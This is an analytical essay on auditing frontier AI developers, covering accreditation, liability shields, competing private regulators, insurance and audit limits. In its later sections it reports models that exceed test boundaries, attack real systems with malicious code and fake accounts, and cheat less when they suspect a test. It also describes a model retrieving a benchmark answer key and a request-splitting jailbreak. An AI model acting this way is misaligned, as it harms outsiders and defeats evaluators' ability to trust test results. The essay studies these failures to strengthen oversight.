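Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program to help customers recognize competent auditors. It would offer a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and additional qualifications in specialties such as biosecurity. California took a step in this direction in September 2026 with AB 1405, a law that CIO Dive reports creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity.

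Strict accreditation could shut out good testers and leave developers with few auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues reply that unaccredited experts could still do limited technical work under an accredited lead auditor, and that academics could train to become auditors. These options help individual experts more than they help specialist organizations that want to lead audits.

Accredited auditors can still be lenient, and developers can seek out the ones who are. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a nonprofit overseer, modeled on the PCAOB, that would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. The overseer could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

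The AI industry, the auditors or a single government might capture such a body. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the body several sources of funding, appointing many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and letting more than one government appoint and remove members. Involving several governments looks sensible given that the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. But governments that disagree about AI may struggle to agree on a board, and the body couldn't fine anyone without national laws that authorize it.

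Auditors may also need some legal protection, since a developer could sue a small audit organization over a critical report. Brundage and colleagues support a "safe harbor" for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practices. They warn against making it so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when someone gets hurt.

### What about small developers?

By these estimates, a level 1 audit would cost between 6% and 12% of yearly revenue for a company with $5 million in revenue, and less than 0.1% for one with $1 billion. Computing alone can be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided for free.

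Brundage and colleagues would limit their proposal to developers near the frontier, and they hope automation will lower the price. But they define the frontier by what a model can do, so a small company with a very capable model would still face the full cost. Illinois legislators instead chose a revenue threshold. SB 315, which they passed in 2026, would require yearly independent audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill and the governor had signaled an intention to sign it. A revenue threshold spares small firms the cost of an audit, but it also exempts a low-revenue company that builds a dangerous model.

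### A certificate as a shield in court

Fathom, an American nonprofit, promotes what it calls independent verification organizations. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety goals, licensed private organizations compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and developers choose whether to take part. The aim is to avoid relying on developers to judge themselves or on governments to keep up with the technology. Developers who take part would gain public trust and "legal clarity".

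That legal clarity could have been worth a lot of money. An early version of California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

Such a shield can weaken the reason to be careful. Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million in damages but could cut that to $6 million by spending $3 million on precautions. The precautions are worth buying because they save $4 million. If a certificate lets the developer escape 80% of any damages, the same precautions save it only $800,000, so it has no financial reason to buy them unless the certifier requires them.

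Fathom would rely on certifiers to hold AI companies to a strict standard. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes its plan as giving companies some protection from liability in exchange for meeting a heightened standard of care. The plan depends on certifiers staying strict while they compete for clients. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies broad protection in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions couldn't have prevented.

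The version of SB 813 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, has no such presumption. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI. Audits remain voluntary. A state agency has until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for verification organizations and procedures for suspending them. The law allows the audited company to pay its auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

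The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill. It objected that the state would endorse auditors without requiring any minimum experience, and that companies would feel pressure to buy audits in case someone sued them. The complaint about experience is reasonable, though the agency can still add a requirement. The late amendments also removed a commission that would have written safety standards, which leaves it unclear what standards the audits will follow. The complaint about pressure is weaker, because a voluntary audit changes behavior only if going without one puts a company at a disadvantage.

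### Private regulators that compete

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose making participation compulsory. They developed the idea from an earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would set a goal, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators. Each company would have to hire one, which could write rules, monitor the company and fine it. They want to fix two failures: governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and industry groups that write the rules instead make decisions about values that should belong to elected governments.

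Companies would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark reply that regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on results, because the government would revoke the license of any that missed its goal. To keep that threat believable, the government could limit each regulator's share of the market. This would avoid the problem with audit firms, which are too few for the government to close one.

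This reply works better for car accidents, which are common enough to count, than for disasters so rare that even a lax regulator could go years without one. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could also test a regulator's safeguards by attacking them. That would reveal more, but it requires some of the technical skill that governments are short of.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government should pay such regulators. In the model, a reward for each unsafe company they catch gives regulators no reason to be thorough. Suppose thorough checks cost a regulator an extra $1 million per company, and the reward is $2 million. Companies that know their regulator is thorough behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses $1 million on each company it checks.

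Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator except those that miss unsafe behavior they should have found. With the same figures, a thorough regulator keeps $1 million. A lax one keeps the full $2 million unless the government notices what it missed, so being thorough is more profitable only if the government notices more than half the time. Private regulators can extend the government's reach, but the government still needs to be able to check their work.

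### Insurers as customers

Voluntary audits depend on someone demanding them, as fire insurers did for electrical equipment. An insurer that covers mistakes by AI systems could charge less to businesses that use audited models, which would give developers a reason to have their models audited. But some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies because they can't estimate the risk.

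Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI from their policies, so that businesses know which risks they still have to cover. They also want governments to buy AI only from developers with explicit AI insurance, and to require audits when the AI is for uses such as health and defense.

Insurers have little reason to care about losses beyond what they have agreed to pay. Suppose a disaster would cost society $10 billion, but the AI developer's policy pays at most $100 million. If a $1 million audit cuts the yearly chance of the disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, it saves society an average of $5 million a year but saves the insurer only $50,000, so the insurer won't demand it. The insurer might demand an audit if claims over AI customer-service agents were costing it $20 million a year and the audit could cut that by $2 million.

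Brundage and colleagues agree that insurance suits everyday risks from using AI better than the uncertain dangers of developing frontier models. They add that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't prioritize selling to businesses, so customers may not put pressure on them. They think legal requirements could fill such gaps, but warn that mandates could burden developers without making AI much safer.

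### Who would sell the audits?

Many of the people behind these proposals could benefit from them. Staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test models, helped write the January 2026 paper, as did staff of UL Solutions, a commercial testing company, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies AI agents and arranges their insurance. The paper notes that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

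Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and cofounded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits and plans to run some pilots. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its funders include Fathom, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and current and former employees of frontier developers, though no donor provides most of the money. Several AI companies have offered it free use of their models. Gillian Hadfield and Fathom's Bri Treece advise AVERI. Jack Clark, Hadfield's coauthor, works at Anthropic, which their proposal would regulate. Fathom accepts no corporate donations.

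The proposals share supporters and advisers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached the same view. These ties don't make the proposals wrong, and people who already test AI models are well placed to know what an audit requires. A better test than this agreement would be to give two audit teams the same access to one developer, keep them apart, and compare their conclusions.

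## Where does the comparison with AI break down?

Even an auditor with full access and no conflicts of interest would face some problems that are worse at an AI developer than at a bank or a kettle factory. For example, an AI system can harm people who never chose to use it.

### Harm to people outside the deal

Suppose two developers sell equally useful models, and an auditor has perfectly measured and published the risks of both. The table shows yearly figures per customer, with prices that just cover each developer's costs.

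| | Careful developer | Risky developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the customer | $100 | $100 |
| Price | $60 | $50 |
| Expected harm to the customer | $1 | $4 |
| **Customer's gain** | **$39** | **$46** |
| Expected harm to outsiders | $5 | $30 |
| **Society's gain** | **$34** | **$16** |

A customer who reads the audit and cares only about its own gain will choose the risky developer, which leaves the customer $7 better off and society $18 worse off. A more accurate audit would not change this choice, because the customer already has all the information.

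If courts made developers liable for all harm to outsiders, the careful developer would have to charge $65 and the risky one $80, and customers would switch to the careful one. They would switch as long as developers expected to pay for more than 28% of the harm. The share could fall below that if victims can't prove which model caused the harm, or if a disaster costs more than the developer owns. Regulation could still work in those cases by requiring the careful developer's precautions, but the regulator would have to know which precautions are worth their cost. Courts and regulators could both use the audit as evidence.

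An AI system's actions can affect outsiders, as a 2026 security test showed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm. The model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so this rate doesn't show how often a customer's agent would do the same.

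Customers have some reason to care about harm to outsiders. A business whose agent breaks into a stranger's computers may face a lawsuit and bad publicity, so it may pay more for a safer model. But this incentive is weak when the harm comes from someone else's use of the same model. For example, a shop that uses a model to answer emails loses nothing if a terrorist uses the same model to design a virus.

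Industrial pollution has long raised the problem of harm to outsiders. The plants in Gujarat harmed their neighbors, and the worst polluters cleaned up because they feared the regulator. Financial audits face a milder form of this problem because investors who rely on a company's accounts bear much of the loss if the accounts are wrong, although a bank's collapse can also hurt people who never invested in it.

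### How safe is safe enough?

A court or regulator that wants to use an audit also needs to know what result is acceptable. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a model gives useful help with 0.3% of dangerous chemistry requests. The model passes if its developer has set a limit of 1% and fails if the limit is 0.1%.

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits of how an AI system's parts work with each other, with other systems or with people. Fewer than 5% of the 58 cited an established standard or certification. Together, they proposed or used more than 28 approaches to assess 33 qualities, such as robustness, fairness and trust. One was presented as an audit of systems for detecting skin cancer but measured only the models' performance. A model that passed such an audit could still give a hospital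 wrong diagnoses if the hospital's software garbled the patient records.

Davis and colleagues contrast AI auditing with aerospace, where outside auditors follow a set standard and test the system as a whole for faults that arise at that level. The comparison may be too harsh on AI auditing today, because their review is better evidence about academic research than about what commercial certifiers now do. Its literature search dates from November 2024, about two-thirds of the documents propose or conceptualize audits instead of applying an existing method, and it excluded ISO standards.

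Supporters of AI auditing can point out that every industry starts without standards, and that AI already has ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and the EU's code of practice. These help, but a company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 while choosing its own limits on risk. Financial auditors face a milder version of this problem, since the legal test for whether an error is material contains no number, but they share detailed rules about what counts as income or debt.

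Researchers may eventually agree on how to measure the help a model gives to someone making a weapon. Even then, someone would have to decide how much help is too much, weighing the benefits to users against the danger to everyone else. Neither a developer nor its auditor has any special authority to make that choice for the public.

### Failures too rare to test for

A strict limit on a model's failure rate can be very hard to check. If a model fails in a share *p* of uses, the chance that *n* independent tests are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 tests, that chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so an auditor who sees 300 clean tests can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives a quick estimate of this upper bound.

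| Clean tests | Failure rate the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence | Failures that could still occur in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | Above 0.0001% | 1 |

To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, an auditor needs to run about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. Three million tests cost $3 million if each is a short question at $1, and $300 million if each is a long task by an agent at $100. The tests must also be independent and resemble real use, because asking the same question three million times shows only how the model answers that question.

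A small sample of tests can easily miss a serious failure, as Anthropic's records show. In July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of about one per 47,000 transcripts. If failures occurred at that rate, 300 tests would miss them more than 99% of the time.

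The scan had also missed some transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering records to share with METR, which suggests that an outside check can be useful even before the evaluator starts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged. The search found no other incidents as severe, although a Claude model reviewing a transcript may miss the same things as the Claude model that produced it.

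Testers can look for the conditions in which a model is most likely to fail instead of picking cases at random, just as financial auditors individually check the largest and strangest items. AISI saw Mythos 5 go out of bounds nine times in only 43 runs. Targeted testing is the best answer to the sampling problem, and one bad result proves that a failure is possible. But testers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place. Testers also can't infer the failure rate in ordinary use from the rate under unusual conditions.

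One forged invoice rarely matters to a company's accounts, but an AI failure could be a disaster even if it happens only once in a million answers. Aircraft makers also have to prevent rare disasters, but their engineers can bend a wing until it breaks and calculate how much stronger it is than it needs to be. Nobody can yet calculate a similar safety margin for a model's behavior.

### When the model suspects a test

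Even three million clean tests are weak evidence if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended, in 96% of cases in one test. This figure doesn't show that the model was sure it was being evaluated or that it acted on the suspicion.

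If models behave differently in tests than in real use, a safety claim can be badly wrong. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that schemes in 5% of tests, whose developer claims that it schemes in less than 10% of real use. If the model schemes 20 percentage points more often in real use than in tests, the true rate is 25%.

An average score can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in settings that look like tests than in settings that look like real use. Suppose one model always behaves well in the first kind of setting and always badly in the second, while another behaves well half the time in both. If half the cases come from each kind of setting, both models score 50%, however many cases the auditor runs. To tell them apart, the auditor has to score the two kinds of setting separately and compare the results.

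Reading what a model writes isn't enough to detect whether it suspects a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found signs of test recognition inside a model in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavior tests, Anthropic's tools linked test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The system card, cheema complains, includes little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

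The strongest evidence against treating every good test result as an act comes from OpenAI. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its results in opposite directions. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its models are safer than its tests suggest, but the experiment is a good reason not to assume that models always behave better when they suspect a test.

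A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. When peralice began the instructions by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. The two experiments may not conflict, because the added line revealed that the task was a test and also hinted at what it measured.

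Volkswagen's cars also behaved better in tests, because engineers had written software to detect the tests. An AI model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, so an auditor can't count on finding an engineer who was responsible or an email that proves intent.

Auditors have a few partial remedies. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily models can spot a given test, which could help evaluators replace the tests that are easiest to spot. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal workings so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Auditors would need access to the model's internals to use this method. The nearest equivalent of a road test is to watch the model in real use, and OpenAI's *How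 we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring and simulation of deployment among the company's methods.

An evaluator can also refuse to give a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions one that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test. Declining resembles a financial auditor's disclaimer and is more honest than issuing a clean result the evaluator doesn't believe.

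In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence, even if the model seems to think that nothing is real. They base this advice on simulations that recreated the July incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

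Good behavior is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Audits that go out of date

peralice's experiment also illustrates how quickly a finding can expire. An earlier post by the same researcher had discussed how models often kept cheating when it was obvious that they were in a test. Fable 5.2 broke the pattern four days later.

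A company's accounts for 2025 will still describe 2025 correctly in ten years. But customers read an AI audit to learn what a system will do next, and Brundage and colleagues warn that the audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". Developers adjust their models and the software around them, and users find new uses for them. If an audit takes three months and the developer replaces its main model every two months, the report will always describe an old model.

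Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors specify the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters, such as management and safety culture, in depth. They would also conduct a review after a new release or a serious incident, and software would monitor for changes between reviews.

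Some audit findings still matter after a developer releases a new model. If an auditor discovers that nobody on the board reads the safety team's reports, a new model doesn't make that less worrying. It is harder to decide which technical changes need a new review. Suppose a developer makes 50 changes a year and a thorough review costs $1 million. Reviewing all of them costs $50 million, while reviewing the five most important costs $5 million but depends on someone picking the right five. If the developer picks them, it has a reason to call a risky change minor.

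Factories change their products too, so Underwriters Laboratories kept returning to inspect production. But a kettle factory needs new parts or tools to change its kettles, while an AI developer can change a product for all users at once by editing a few lines of instructions.

### A handful of clients

An auditor with 1,000 equally profitable clients loses 0.1% of its profit if one of them leaves. An auditor that specializes in frontier developers might have only three clients and would lose a third of its profit. It would therefore be much more tempted to stay silent about a problem, even if it is large and well known in its field.

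Brundage and colleagues report that developers can already substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use nonpublic information. They propose standard contract terms, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Waiting periods could worsen the shortage of auditors, because someone who leaves a developer may be one of the few people able to audit its rivals.

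Finance has the opposite imbalance, with thousands of listed companies and four dominant audit firms, so losing one client rarely threatens a firm.

The small number of developers also has an advantage. A supervisor could repeat part of every frontier audit every year, which would be impossible with thousands of companies. The developers are rich enough to pay for a common fund. If six of them each contributed $5 million a year, the fund would have $30 million a year to pay auditors it chose itself. Auditors could further reduce their dependence on developers by working for banks and hospitals that use AI. But if the fund were voluntary, a developer that disliked its audit results could leave, and the fund would lose a sixth of its budget.

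The small number of developers also weakens their customers' bargaining power. Davis and colleagues point out that a few companies supply the models inside millions of other systems. They describe how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Claude without warning and could appeal only through a Google Form. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. The case wasn't about auditing, but a customer in that position is unlikely to persuade its supplier to buy a better audit.

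### Findings that help attackers

Publishing an AI audit's findings can help people misuse the model, whereas publishing a restaurant's C grade doesn't help anyone poison its customers. If an auditor reports that a model will explain how to make a weapon when the user splits the request into five harmless-looking questions, readers can use the same method to get that explanation.

Publishing the details of a test can also spoil it. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a web research test called BrowseComp, noticed that the questions looked like a benchmark. It guessed which one, found the answer key and used it, so its score partly reflected its skill at finding answer keys.

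Brundage and colleagues would keep such details out of the public version of the audit report. That protects the secrets but makes it harder for customers to judge the audit. A company may also keep an embarrassing finding out of the public version by calling it dangerous.

A deadline limits this kind of abuse. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each week of discovering a flaw on their own. If the developer fixes the flaw in four weeks and the auditor then publishes it, attackers have an 8% chance of finding it before the fix. If the developer knows the flaw will stay secret and takes a year to fix it, the chance rises to 65%. The auditor could therefore agree to wait for a fixed period and tell a regulator if the developer misses the deadline.

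This works for flaws that someone can fix. But a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies, so a detailed report could remain useful to attackers for years. The public could still learn that the model has a weakness, how severe it is and which uses to avoid, without learning how to exploit it.

Banks pose a milder version of the same problem, since an auditor who publicly warns of a run can start one. Software companies limit the risk of disclosure by showing their SOC 2 reports only to customers, but that doesn't help outsiders whom the software might harm.

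### Money, methods or law?

The table ranks these differences from the easiest to remedy with money to the one that most needs law.

| Difference | Main remedy | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Few clients | Money, through a common fund that chooses the auditors | Developers can leave unless the law makes them pay |
| Audits go out of date | Money for repeated reviews, plus automated monitoring | Deciding which changes need a new review |
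| Rare failures | Money for more tests, then better ways to search for failures | Disasters too rare for any affordable number of tests |
| Findings help attackers | Better methods, such as redaction and deadlines for repairs | Flaws that nobody can fix |
| Models recognize tests | Better methods, such as realistic tests and monitoring of real use | Proving that good behavior in a test will continue outside it |
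| No agreed limit on risk | Better methods to measure the risk, and law to set the limit | Disagreement about how much risk is acceptable |
| Harm to outsiders | Law, through liability or regulation | Disasters that cost more than a developer can pay |

A problem that needs law can be easier to solve than a technical one. A legislature could make developers liable for harm to outsiders with rules like those courts already apply to polluters, but it couldn't usefully order auditors to certify that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use, because nobody yet knows how to establish that. In the meantime, auditors should give more weight to bad behavior in a test than to good behavior.
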